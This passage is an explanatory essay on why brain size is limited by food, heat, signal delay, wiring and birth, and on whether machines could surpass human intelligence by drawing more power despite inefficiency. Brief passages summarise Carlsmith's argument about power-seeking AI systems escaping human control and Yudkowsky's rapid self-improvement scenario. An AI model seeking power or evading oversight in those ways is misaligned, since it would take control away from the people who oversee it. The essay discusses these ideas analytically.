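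It is unclear whether the brain needed this help. Ordinary blood flow already keeps the human brain within a few tenths of a degree of the body, and more flow could do the same for a larger brain. Falk's hypothesis also fits poorly with the evidence from exercise. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that heat loss through the skull and face works less well during exercise that overheats the body, when a radiator would be most useful. The fossil pattern is inconclusive. A growing brain needs more drainage whatever its temperature, so the extra veins could be a result of brain growth.

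### Could a warmer body support a larger brain?

Body temperature might also affect how much food an animal can gather. In *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes*, Lingam (2022) added temperature to Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's feeding-time model. In the resulting model, each extra degree raises the energy needs of the body and brain by about 8% but food intake per hour by about 21%. A 70-kilogram primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support 34 billion neurons at 37 °C and 85 billion at 38.3 °C, almost as many as a human has.

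This large effect comes from the gap between 8% and 21%. If intake also rose by 8%, the two changes would cancel and temperature would make no difference. Lingam took the higher rate from data on warm-blooded land vertebrates because no figure for primates was available. The supply of fruit also doesn't grow when an animal moves and digests faster. Lingam presents the model as exploratory, and nobody knows whether human ancestors were warmer than living people.

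Comparisons between species suggest a much weaker effect. Gillooly and McCoy (2014), in *Brain size varies with temperature in vertebrates*, studied 148 species and found that warmer ones have larger brains for their body size. At human body temperature, their fitted trend implies that brain size increases by about 6% per degree. Within the main groups, the trend appeared only among cold-blooded animals, so it may not apply to differences between primates.

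### How far can a signal travel in 10 milliseconds?

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this delay to compare brains with computers in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* excerpts. Suppose that a signal must be able to travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds. The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so the two points can be no farther apart than

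120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m

A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of

(π ÷ 6) × 0.6³ = 0.113 m³

That is 113 litres, or about 80 human brains. For signals at the speed of light, the same calculation gives

300,000,000 m/s × 0.005 s = 1,500,000 m, or 1,500 km

(π ÷ 6) × 1,500,000³ = about 1.8 × 10^18 m³

Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about a third of this, and calls it eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the limit for a brain. At the full speed of light, the difference is slightly more than nineteen orders of magnitude. Bostrom's volume would be right for signals travelling at about 70% of the speed of light, which is close to their speed in glass fibre. The correction barely affects the argument, since either volume is about that of a dwarf planet.

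For brains, the assumed speed matters much more. Only thick axons coated in myelin, a fatty insulator, come near 120 metres per second. Most axons in grey matter have no myelin, and Karbowski cites a speed of 2.3 metres per second for one a micrometre thick. Speed in such axons rises with the square root of thickness, so the average cortical axon would carry signals at about 1.3 metres per second. In 5 milliseconds, a signal would travel only about 6 millimetres. The human brain is already far too large for its ordinary axons to meet Bostrom's condition.

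Brains limit signal delay by keeping most connections short and using faster fibres for the long ones. According to Hofman, the fastest fibres cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. However, Scientific American reports that doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use while making its signals only about 40% faster. Doubling the speed this way would require an axon four times as wide, which would use four times the energy and take up 16 times the space.

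The 10-millisecond limit is also a chosen threshold. It matches Bostrom's estimate that the brain can perform at most about 100 steps in sequence per second. A larger brain with longer delays would still work, but it would think or react more slowly. Elephants seem to tolerate such delays, since signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Delay therefore gradually reduces the benefit of extra brain tissue, but there is no size at which it stops the brain from working.

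### Wiring takes up space

If every unit in a network connects to every other, 1,000 units need about a million connections and 2,000 units need four million. Real brains avoid most of this growth by connecting each region to only some of the others, but wiring still takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains. White matter, which consists mainly of long-range axons, makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Hofman's trend line predicts that it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

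Hofman estimates from such trends that a primate brain would reach its greatest processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, roughly two and a half times the human size. Beyond that size, the deeper structures and the cerebellum would have to start shrinking because the cortex and its wiring grow faster than the rest of the brain. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, they would be gone. Hofman also cites an earlier model in which the best size is about twice the present human volume.

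These estimates are a useful warning about diminishing returns, but the exact numbers are very uncertain. The human brain is the largest in the primate data, so the figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres lies far beyond the measurements. Hofman also measured volumes, not processing power, and had to assume that processing power falls once the deeper structures shrink. As he acknowledges, the estimate applies only to brains organised like those of present primates.

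### Does birth limit brain size?

A human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. The traditional explanation, often called the obstetrical dilemma, is that walking upright favoured a narrow pelvis while intelligence favoured a large head. On this view, babies have to be born early, before their heads grow too big, which would explain why they are so helpless.

The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth, with Herman Pontzer and others, has proposed that the mother's energy supply sets the timing of birth, rather than the width of her pelvis. During pregnancy, a woman's energy use rises towards about twice her basal metabolic rate, which may be close to the most she can sustain for months. The fetus eventually needs more energy than she can supply through the placenta, and birth happens at about that point. On this view, the pelvis could have evolved to be somewhat wider if larger newborns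 had been an advantage.

The fetal brain is only a modest part of that demand. A newborn's brain weighs a little under 400 grams, and at the adult rate of about 14 watts per kilogram it would use

0.38 kg × 14 W/kg = about 5.3 W, or 110 kcal per day

The energy explanation therefore depends on the whole fetus, including its growth and fat, and on how firm the mother's energy limit is. Geometry gives the explanation some support, because a head's width grows only with the cube root of its volume, so a newborn brain 10% larger would need a head about 3%, or roughly 3 millimetres, wider. But a few millimetres can matter in a difficult labour, and both the mother's energy limit and the size of her birth canal may have influenced the timing of birth.

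The brain can keep growing after birth, so neither explanation sets a maximum size for the adult brain. The human brain more than triples in size between birth and adulthood. Hofman argues on similar grounds that the pelvis is unlikely to prevent further growth. A species can postpone more of its brain growth until after birth, but its young then stay helpless for longer and must be fed.

### Which limit comes first?

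Some animals have much larger brains than humans do. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms, and a sperm whale's weighs more. Elephants live in hot places, so it is hard to argue that heat limits a mammal's brain to the human size of 1.4 kilograms. But these animals don't show that a larger brain would be more intelligent. About 97% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and much of a large animal's brain may serve its large body.

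To see which problem a human would meet first, the table compares today's brain with one of 3,500 cubic centimetres, using the exponents above.

| | Human brain | Brain 2.5 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 44 W |
| Food for the brain (kcal per day) | 410 | 910 |
| Blood flow (litres per minute) | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Warming of the blood | 0.4 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Distance across (human = 1) | 1 | 1.36 |
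| White matter | 35% | about half |

The temperature would stay the same, and signals would travel about a third farther. Food is the largest difficulty for a wild primate. At the intake rate used in the 2012 feeding model, a 70-kilogram primate on raw food would need about two more hours of feeding a day to get another 500 kilocalories. A person with a kitchen could easily eat that much, so even the difficulty of getting enough food depends on circumstances.

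Evolution treats a cost differently from a hard limit. Nothing can pass a hard limit, however great the benefit: an axon so thin that it fires at random is useless to any animal. A cost only has to be worth paying. Natural selection stops enlarging the brain when one more gram costs more in survival and offspring than it returns. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Extra brain tissue | Gain in surviving offspring | Loss in surviving offspring | Net effect |
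|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 g | 3% | 1% | +2% |
| Second 100 g | 2% | 1.5% | +0.5% |
| Third 100 g | 1% | 2% | −1% |

Selection would favour adding the first 200 grams but not the third 100, although the larger brain would work well. Signal delay and wiring reduce the gains from a larger brain, while the need for food, slow growth and difficult births add to the losses. If food became easier to find and the loss from the third 100 grams fell to 0.5%, brains would start evolving to be larger again with no change in their physics.

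The size at which brains stop evolving to be larger can also fall, as it probably did when the brains of island goats and dwarf hippos shrank. Their neurons faced the same limits on heat and signal speed as their mainland ancestors' neurons, but each gram of brain had become harder to supply with energy.

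## What is the argument that machines can surpass us by using more power?

A larger brain needs more food, takes longer to grow and makes birth more difficult, but a computer doesn't have to find food, grow up or be born. Several writers on artificial intelligence have therefore argued that machines could become more intelligent than people even if they use energy far less efficiently than a brain, because engineers can give them so much more of it. The argument works only if the extra power outweighs the inefficiency and more computation produces better thinking as well as more of it.

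### How the argument developed

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) starts from the smallest computer that could match a human brain's processing power and memory. Any hardware beyond that gives the machine an advantage, since people can't enlarge their brains. Sotala suggests that extra processors might work like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more lines of thought at once and weigh more considerations before deciding.

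Sotala measures this advantage in processing power, not in watts, and says nobody knows how much a mind needs. The estimates in the paper range from 10^11 to 10^25 operations per second. Much of that gap arises because the high figures are for copying a human brain in detail, while the low ones are for any program that thinks equally well.

Two years later, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom named skull volume and metabolism as the most obvious limits on an animal's number of neurons. He wrote that computer hardware is "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits", and that a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Scalability is one of ten advantages on his list, which also includes speed, reliability and easy copying. Bostrom doesn't calculate how much power a superhuman machine would need. He also concedes that in 2014 the brain's computing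 power still compared well with that of digital computers, although the largest supercomputers had come within the range of estimates for the brain.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists energy, cell count, communication speed and memory among the limits on human thought. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that systems free of some or all of these limits could learn and reason much better than people. This is background to the paper's main argument, which concerns whether people will build capable, power-seeking AI systems and then lose control of them. "Power" there means control over the world rather than electricity. The main argument requires machines that outperform the best humans at certain important tasks, whether through more electricity or better design.

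Some people in online debates about AI risk argue that a brain thinks on 10 or 20 watts, so once researchers understand its algorithms, it should be fairly easy to run them on thousands or even millions of watts. This version of the argument assumes that researchers already have the algorithms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on speed instead in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single spike:

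1,000,000,000 operations per second ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000 spikes per second

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 times faster than a neuron

Yudkowsky and Soares use this calculation to illustrate how fast human-style thinking could in principle run on existing hardware, not to estimate what it takes to simulate a neuron. The calculation counts steps in sequence, so it doesn't show how many transistors must work side by side or how much energy they would use. A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast also does 10,000 times as much work each second. At the brain's efficiency it would need 200 kilowatts, and if every thought took a thousand times as much energy as in a brain, it would need 200 megawatts. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, includes this condition when it says that a computer could do the brain's work in a millionth of the time if it had a million times the computing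 power.

Yudkowsky has also argued that machines could be much more efficient than brains. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes and disputes a 2021 statement of this view. By the essay's summary, the statement was that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If machines did become more efficient than brains, they could match us on less than 20 watts, and the argument about surplus power would be unnecessary.

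### The four premises

Put together, these statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Costs peculiar to organisms, such as finding food and raising helpless young, hold down the size of brains.
2. More computation yields more intelligence.
3. People can give a machine vastly more power than a brain uses.
4. The machine's inefficiency is smaller than its surplus of power.

If all four are true, machines can exceed human intelligence without matching the brain's efficiency. Bostrom and Carlsmith focus on the limits of brains and how hardware escapes them. They say much less about machines' inefficiency, which would cancel any surplus of power if it were large enough.

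The biological evidence mostly supports the claim about organisms, but some popular versions cite the wrong limit. *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes human intelligence as an accidental marker that depends partly on how large a skull can pass through a primate's birth canal, and AISafety.info also mentions the birth canal. But the human brain more than triples in size after birth, so the birth canal doesn't set the adult maximum. Food is a better example of a biological limit. Signal delay and wiring also constrain machines, because a data centre needs cables and signals take time to cross it.

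Natural selection stops enlarging a brain once the energy used by extra tissue reduces an animal's number of offspring by more than the tissue's benefits increase it. Because brain tissue uses so much energy, this can happen while the benefits of more tissue are still large. However, nobody knows how quickly those benefits decline as brains grow, and because they are measured in offspring, they may not track intelligence closely. Brains may also have stopped growing because more tissue would have been of little use, in which case removing the energy limit would achieve little.

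These writers support the claim that more computation yields more intelligence largely by comparing living things. Bostrom points to the gap in achievement between humans and other apes, and Carlsmith to differences among people and between species. Sotala cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about machines, which can use extra computation quite differently from a brain.

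### How many brains' worth of work?

A simple formula combines the claims about power and inefficiency:

brain-equivalents = P ÷ (20 W × f)

P is the machine's total power in watts, including what it uses for cooling. The inefficiency factor, f, is how many times more power the machine needs than a human brain to do the same mental work at the same speed. One brain-equivalent is the mental work of one human brain. If f is 1,000, the machine needs 20 kilowatts to match one person, so 100 megawatts gives

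100,000,000 W ÷ (20 W × 1,000) = 5,000 brain-equivalents

| Inefficiency factor (f) | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 50 million |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 5 | 50 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Both amounts of power are realistic. OpenAI reportedly used 30 megawatts to train GPT-4, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes companies' plans for gigawatt-scale sites in US states such as Texas.

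A 100-megawatt machine does more than one person's work as long as f is below 5 million, and a 1-gigawatt machine as long as f is below 50 million. For a 1-gigawatt machine to match an organisation of 1,000 people, f would have to be 50,000 or less. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write that brains learn and adapt on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. The argument succeeds easily if the factor is a hundred but fails if it is a billion, and "orders of magnitude" could mean either.

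The value of f also depends on the task. A pocket calculator does long multiplication faster than anyone on a tiny fraction of a watt, so for that task f is far below 1. If a machine's software can't do a task at all, f is in effect infinite, and more electricity doesn't help.

The formula applies to a machine that is already running, so it omits the energy used to train it. AISafety.info points out that the computing power used to create a model can then run huge numbers of copies, so developers can spread the training energy over all the work those copies do.

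The work must also be worth the price of the electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one brain-equivalent costs $2 an hour if f is 1,000 and $2,000 an hour if f is 1 million. Few employers would pay $2,000 an hour for ordinary office work, although some might pay it for work that no person could do.

### Many minds or one greater mind?

The table measures how much work a machine does, but it doesn't show that the work adds up to one mind greater than ours. A machine rated at 5,000 brain-equivalents could be running 5,000 separate programs that are each about as clever as a person, one such program 5,000 times as fast, or a single system that reasons better than any human. The formula gives the same number in all three cases. Five thousand average chess players who consult each other before every move would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

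Extra power can't always buy speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from using n processors instead of one:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

where p is the share of the work that the processors can do side by side. If 95% of a task can run in parallel and the remaining 5% has to go step by step, 1,000 processors give

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = about 20

Even an unlimited number of processors could not make the work more than 20 times faster. Sotala adds a partial answer from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that as people take on larger problems, the parallel part of the work usually grows while the step-by-step part stays about the same. A thousand processors may therefore handle a much bigger problem in the same time, even if they can't finish the original one a thousand times sooner. The brain itself is massively parallel, so at least part of intelligence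 must suit parallel hardware.

AISafety.info notes that the line between many well-coordinated systems and one large system is blurry. Copies of one program share the same structure, so they could exchange information and skills much more easily than people can. A large group of them might also outperform human experts at any job that divides into parts, such as checking a long computer program for errors, even if no single copy is cleverer than a person. For a problem that needs one difficult idea, more copies help only if one of them can think of it.

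### Birds and planes

Planes use much more energy than birds, but they fly faster and carry far heavier loads. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo uses this comparison to argue against treating the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency as evidence that transformative AI is far off.

Kokotajlo imagines two debates between characters called Shorty and Longs. In the debate about AI, Shorty says that the most important variables are the size of a neural network and how long it trains, so human-level AI should follow within a few years once engineers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs replies that brains learn by a different method, need less data and have many features that neural networks lack.

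The other debate takes place in the late 1800s. Shorty predicts that people will build a flying machine soon after engines match bird muscle in power per kilogram. Longs objects that birds flap, soar long distances, and steer in ways that nobody understands. Longs was right about birds, but engineers built planes without first explaining how birds do all these things.

Kokotajlo guessed that power per kilogram was the decisive variable before seeing any figures, then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its power per kilogram was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data on other engines, mostly from before 1910. Their power per kilogram rose over time, and powered flight arrived around when it matched that of bird muscle. Human muscle at its best produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, so these may have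 been the first engines that could drive a flying machine much better than a person could.

Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, and the value for bird muscle comes from a single species. Many of the steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive. If the engine makes up half of that weight, as Kokotajlo guesses, the power-to-weight ratios should be twice as high. Kokotajlo doesn't expect this correction to change the overall result, because the two best steam engines in the data don't need it.

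### Would a crude brain ten times larger have evolved?

Kokotajlo then supposes that a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything a human brain can. Kokotajlo argues that human brains would look the same as they do now even if this were true. A brain ten times larger would use about ten times the energy, or up to 250 watts, slow the animal down and make birth harder. Learning for ten times as long would also expose the young to predators and accidents for many more years, so inheriting instincts would be safer than learning.

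Natural selection also acts on small changes in millions of individuals over millions of generations, so complicated improvements can accumulate without a designer having to search for them. Some of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability. Kokotajlo suggests that many instincts exist to direct an animal's behaviour towards reproduction, and that a very capable animal without them would leave few descendants.

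An animal would struggle to feed a 250-watt brain, but a machine can easily draw that much power, since even a kettle uses eight times as much. If an intricate, efficient brain would have evolved whether or not a crude one could do the same job, the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence against the crude design. This reasoning removes an objection to that design but isn't evidence for it. Only experience with machines can show whether a large, simple network is enough.

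Kokotajlo therefore asks critics to show two things about any property that brains have and machines lack: that transformative AI probably requires it, and that engineers won't achieve it soon after they can build large enough machines and train them for long enough. For energy efficiency, the first depends on the value of f in the formula, because machines need to become more efficient only if f is large enough to use up their surplus of power.

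### How good is the comparison with flight?

Kokotajlo calls the history of flight weak evidence about when AI will arrive and would like to see a wider study of inventions that have counterparts in nature. His essay doesn't defend the choice of size and training time as the key variables, and he deliberately defines both loosely.

Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging example. Stars show that fusion can release energy steadily, and someone like Shorty might have named temperature and pressure as the key variables. Physicists have reached temperatures and pressures like those in the sun, but controlling the hot gas has proved much harder. If AI resembles fusion more than flight, a difficult problem may remain even with enough computing power. Critics have also pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once,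 which suggests flight is the easier problem.

The history of flight itself is less tidy than a single trend in engines. Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights, had a far better engine than they did. Invention & Technology's *The Wrights’ Stuff* (1985) gives the Wrights' engine about 12.5 horsepower at 200 pounds, including fuel, while Google Arts & Culture lists 1.5 kilograms per kilowatt for Langley's:

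Wrights: 9,300 W ÷ 91 kg = about 100 W per kilogram

Langley: 1,000 W ÷ 1.5 kg = about 670 W per kilogram

The historian Tom Crouch puts the gap at a factor of four, not nearly seven, perhaps because the figures don't all include the same parts. Either way, Langley's last attempt failed on 8 December 1903, and the Wrights flew nine days later. Crouch explains that the Wrights had spent years designing a plane that needed little power, then fitted a crude engine based on ten-year-old technology.

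This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who accepts that insight and experiment decided who flew first and argues only that engines determined the decade in which it happened. But it makes that claim harder to test, because glider design and wind-tunnel testing were improving in the same years as engines. Better designs or better engines could explain the date of the first flight.

More power can still make a design problem easier. For example, Kokotajlo argued that an aircraft with engines 100 times as powerful could fly with a very simple design: a U-shaped body, a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged a mistake in this example. A low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise a craft that hangs from its rotors, so it would need a control system even with enormous engines.

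The comparison also leaves open which property of a computer corresponds to an engine's power per kilogram. Planes had to match birds in power per kilogram, because a plane must lift its own engine, but they never had to match them in fuel use. A data centre doesn't have to lift anything, and it can draw its electricity from the grid. If size and training time are the key variables, as Kokotajlo assumes, engineers can increase both by using more energy. But if the key variable is useful computation per watt, machines might have to come much closer to the brain's efficiency before they could surpass us.

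## Does the inefficiency of machines cancel their extra power?

Language models produce text for roughly as much energy per word as a human brain uses, sometimes less. Some critics nevertheless put the inefficiency factor, f, in the trillions. A 1-gigawatt machine only just matches one person when f is 50 million, so if the critics are right, no power grid could run even one machine as capable as a person. But they base their figures on the energy needed to imitate a brain, and language models don't imitate neurons in any detail.

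### Ten terawatts for one mind

In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the storage and processing ability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over twice the world's electricity output. He gave the brain 10 watts, which makes f a trillion (10^12). Computers had been doubling their efficiency about every three years. A trillion is about 40 doublings, so at that pace they would take about 120 years to match the brain. Krauss thought thinking machines would need a very different design from the computers of 2015, but he saw no other obstacle in principle.

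Krauss gave no derivation for the 10 terawatts, so Sandberg worked backwards from it. Averaged over all the computers then in use, many of them old, one operation took about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule):

10 TW ÷ 25 nJ = 4 × 10^20 operations per second

Most estimates of the brain's computing power are lower than this. Sandberg cites a median of 10^18 from a collection by AI Impacts, and also mentions a graphics card of the time that used only 0.04 nanojoules per operation. Together these give

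10^18 operations per second × 0.04 nJ = 40 MW

So using a typical estimate of the brain's computing power and a card already on sale reduces Krauss's figure by a factor of 250,000. Sandberg also disputes the rate of improvement. Efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would shorten the 120 years to 63.

### From a simulated mouse cortex to superintelligence

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* makes the objection in more detail. Its authors, Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, propose the equation

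power of a superintelligence = E × f × G × s

where E is the power of one human brain (12 watts in their paper), G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to beat, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

To estimate f, they used a simulation from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reproduce a mouse brain in software. Simulating 10 million neurons of mouse cortex took 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours to compute. Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up by the number of neurons:

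10 million neurons: 270 kW

Mouse brain, 100 million neurons: 2.7 MW

Human brain, 100 billion neurons: 2.7 GW

The next step is to divide by the power of a real brain:

2.7 GW ÷ 12 W = 225 million

The paper has 900 million here, which would be right for a brain that ran on 3 watts. Stiefel and Coggan then multiply by 30,000, because the simulation ran about that much slower than life, and arrive at f = 2.7 × 10^13. With the division corrected, and 28,800 seconds for the eight hours, the result is

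225 million × 28,800 = about 6.5 × 10^12

The paper's figure of 7.7 × 10^13 joules for one second of human thought leads to almost the same value. The table shows how the correction changes the paper's conclusions, using its figure of 1.2 terawatts for US generating capacity.

| | To beat one person (G = 1) | To beat everyone alive (G = 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 810 times US capacity | 6.5 trillion times |
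| Division corrected | 190 times US capacity | 1.6 trillion times |

The correction makes the answer four times smaller, which doesn't rescue the machine. The choice of hardware matters more. The Blue Brain computer performed about 5 billion operations per joule, while Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when the paper appeared, performed 80 billion by the paper's own figures. Frontier could therefore do the same arithmetic for a fifteenth of the energy, although brain simulations spend much of their time waiting for data, so the real saving would probably be smaller. Stiefel and Coggan also accept that a program without precise biological detail might save another factor of 1,000. Applying both savings to a single brain gives

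78 TW ÷ 15 ÷ 1,000 = about 5 GW

This is still the output of several large power stations, but the starting figure of 78 terawatts was 65 times US generating capacity. The estimate can't support a firm limit, because it falls so far once it includes the concessions made in the paper itself.

### Must a machine do the same computation as a brain?

The result depends mainly on Stiefel and Coggan's assumption that an intelligent machine must carry out as much computation as a brain, even if it doesn't copy the brain's structure. They dismiss clever programs as shortcuts, and they don't accept success in limited areas, such as writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. Their conclusion is therefore partly built into their definition of intelligence. Under that definition, a machine that outperformed every living mathematician would not count as intelligent unless its computations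 were as complex as a brain's.

They compare a thinking machine to a car that replaces an ox. The car and the ox are very different, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work for both. This comparison counts against their argument, because it measures work by how far the cart moves, and nobody had to reproduce an ox's muscle cells to build a car.

Arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a person spends a minute on a long multiplication. At 7.8 × 10^13 joules per second of thought, a full simulation of that minute would use

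7.8 × 10^13 J × 60 = 4.7 × 10^15 J

A 1-gigawatt power station would need 54 days to supply this. A pocket calculator gets the same answer with a fraction of a joule.

Sandberg had made the general point in 2016, in reply to Krauss. A computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, but a person takes about an hour, because people have to represent each item in a slow and redundant way. The brain shows that thinking is possible on 20 watts, but a machine using another method could need less or more energy for the same tasks. But Sandberg's examples were mostly narrow tasks, and nobody knew at the time whether such shortcuts existed for most of what people do.

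Even a machine that imitates neurons may not need to simulate them in full detail. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the ion currents in a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the same firing patterns with 13 operations per simulated millisecond.

Simulations have also become much faster. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons, about as many as in the Blue Brain simulation, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, it took 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, where the Blue Brain run took eight hours. Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full power, so each simulated second took about

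30 MW × 32 s = 1 billion joules

compared with 7.8 billion for the Blue Brain run. The two models don't include the same biological detail, so better computing may not account for the whole difference.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used simpler neurons to reach human scale, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The program sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the nodes' peak speed. One reason is that spikes produce very small messages, averaging 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks typically need messages of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. Supercomputers are badly suited to imitating brains, and any value of f that comes from a simulation reflects this mismatch.

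Coggan, writing with Chiel and colleagues, has since described the equation more narrowly, as an estimate of what it would take to mimic the human brain, given what scientists know about its computations. They still regard language models as far from human intelligence, and point out that many things people do easily, such as driving to work, have been very hard for machines. But the difficulty of mimicking a brain limits AI only if there is no other way to build it.

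### Is the brain already near the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jake Cannell, who works on neural networks and graphics processors, argues that the brain's efficiency is already close to the best that conventional computing allows, so machines that match the brain will have little room left for a sudden leap beyond it.

Physics sets a minimum cost for computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature, a value known as the Landauer limit. Cannell argues that practical devices need considerably more, because a switch that operates at the limit makes errors about half the time, and because signals have to travel along wires. For the brain's wiring, Cannell's figures imply about a million kilometres of fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, each carrying about 10 bits per second at 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre:

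10 × 10^18 × 10^-19 J = 1 W

Cannell then treats each synaptic event as a multiplication with 8-bit precision, which would need about 100,000 charge carriers. At 1.6 × 10^-15 joules per event and 10^14 events per second, synapses need at least another 0.16 watts, and perhaps up to a watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, which on these estimates is within about a factor of ten of the practical minimum.

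The answer depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Sandberg describes a model in which a neuron loses only about one bit of information with each spike. By that count, the brain is extremely inefficient, because it could in theory run on less than a billionth of a watt. But if every synapse did as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley model, the brain would be within a factor of about 20 of the Landauer limit. Cannell's assumption of 8-bit multiplications falls between these, and nobody has established how much precision the brain needs.

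Predictions about how quickly AI could improve depend partly on how efficient the brain already is. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. On Yudkowsky's estimate, machines could match the brain and then become hundreds of thousands of times more efficient, perhaps quickly if they designed their own successors. If Cannell is right, most of those gains are unavailable. The essay drew detailed rebuttals, and one participant offered a $250 prize for checking the physics.

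Cannell's figures still weaken the older objection. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a 2021 graphics processor drew about 300 watts and did roughly as many operations per second as a brain, which makes it 30 times less efficient rather than a trillion times. Memory increases the power needed, because one processor could hold less than a thousandth of a brain-sized network. Fetching every connection from memory 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts, which puts f at 15,000 for a machine running a single copy. Even so, a 1-gigawatt data centre could power more than 3,000 such machines.

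### A single power station

Several readers of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made this reply. One wrote that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory", and that a single power station would supply far more energy than any brain uses. Another made the comparison with birds and planes.

Cannell answered that electricity is not free, and that the roughly one million graphics processors a gigawatt could power would cost over $100 billion. At the time, Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year. Cannell also estimated that if each human-level AI needed 20 kilowatts, all the world's electricity could run only 250 million of them. Cannell agreed that energy would not be a tight limit for the first human-level systems, but expected it to become one for anything much more powerful.

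Companies now plan sites of about a gigawatt, so part of this answer is out of date. The figure of 250 million also doesn't seem reassuring. It is an upper limit for f = 1,000, but even a thousandth of it would be a workforce of 250,000 that never sleeps. Cannell's argument is stronger as a reply to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI improves itself a million-fold on the hardware it already has. A large surplus of power lets machines overtake people without such a leap, but they need more chips and power stations to do it, and people would probably notice those being built.

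### Electricity and wages

An inefficient machine can still be cheaper than a person, because electricity costs so little compared with labour. For f = 10,000 and electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

20 W × 10,000 = 200 kW

200 kW × $0.09 per kWh = $18 per hour

One participant in the online debate claimed that electricity for a machine 10,000 times less efficient than a brain would cost less than the local minimum wage, which was $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. After someone else calculated the cost, the participant changed the claim to 1,000 times. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one brain-equivalent costs less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour as long as f is below about 4,000. For a specialist who earns $100 an hour, the threshold is about 55,000.

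These comparisons leave out the chips, which cost much more than the electricity. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists the cost of an Nvidia GB300 chip as $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it. The chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so its electricity costs about 18 cents an hour.

| f | Power for one brain-equivalent | Electricity per hour | Chips and electricity per hour |
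|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 W | $0.002 | $0.02 |
| 1,000 | 20 kW | $1.80 | $23 |
| 10,000 | 200 kW | $18 | $231 |
| 1 million | 20 MW | $1,800 | $23,100 |

If the cost of the chips is included, f has to be below about 300 for a machine to cost less than the federal minimum wage, and below about 4,300 for it to cost less than $100 an hour. The argument from wages therefore still works for a moderately inefficient machine, but with less than a tenth of the margin that electricity prices alone suggest.

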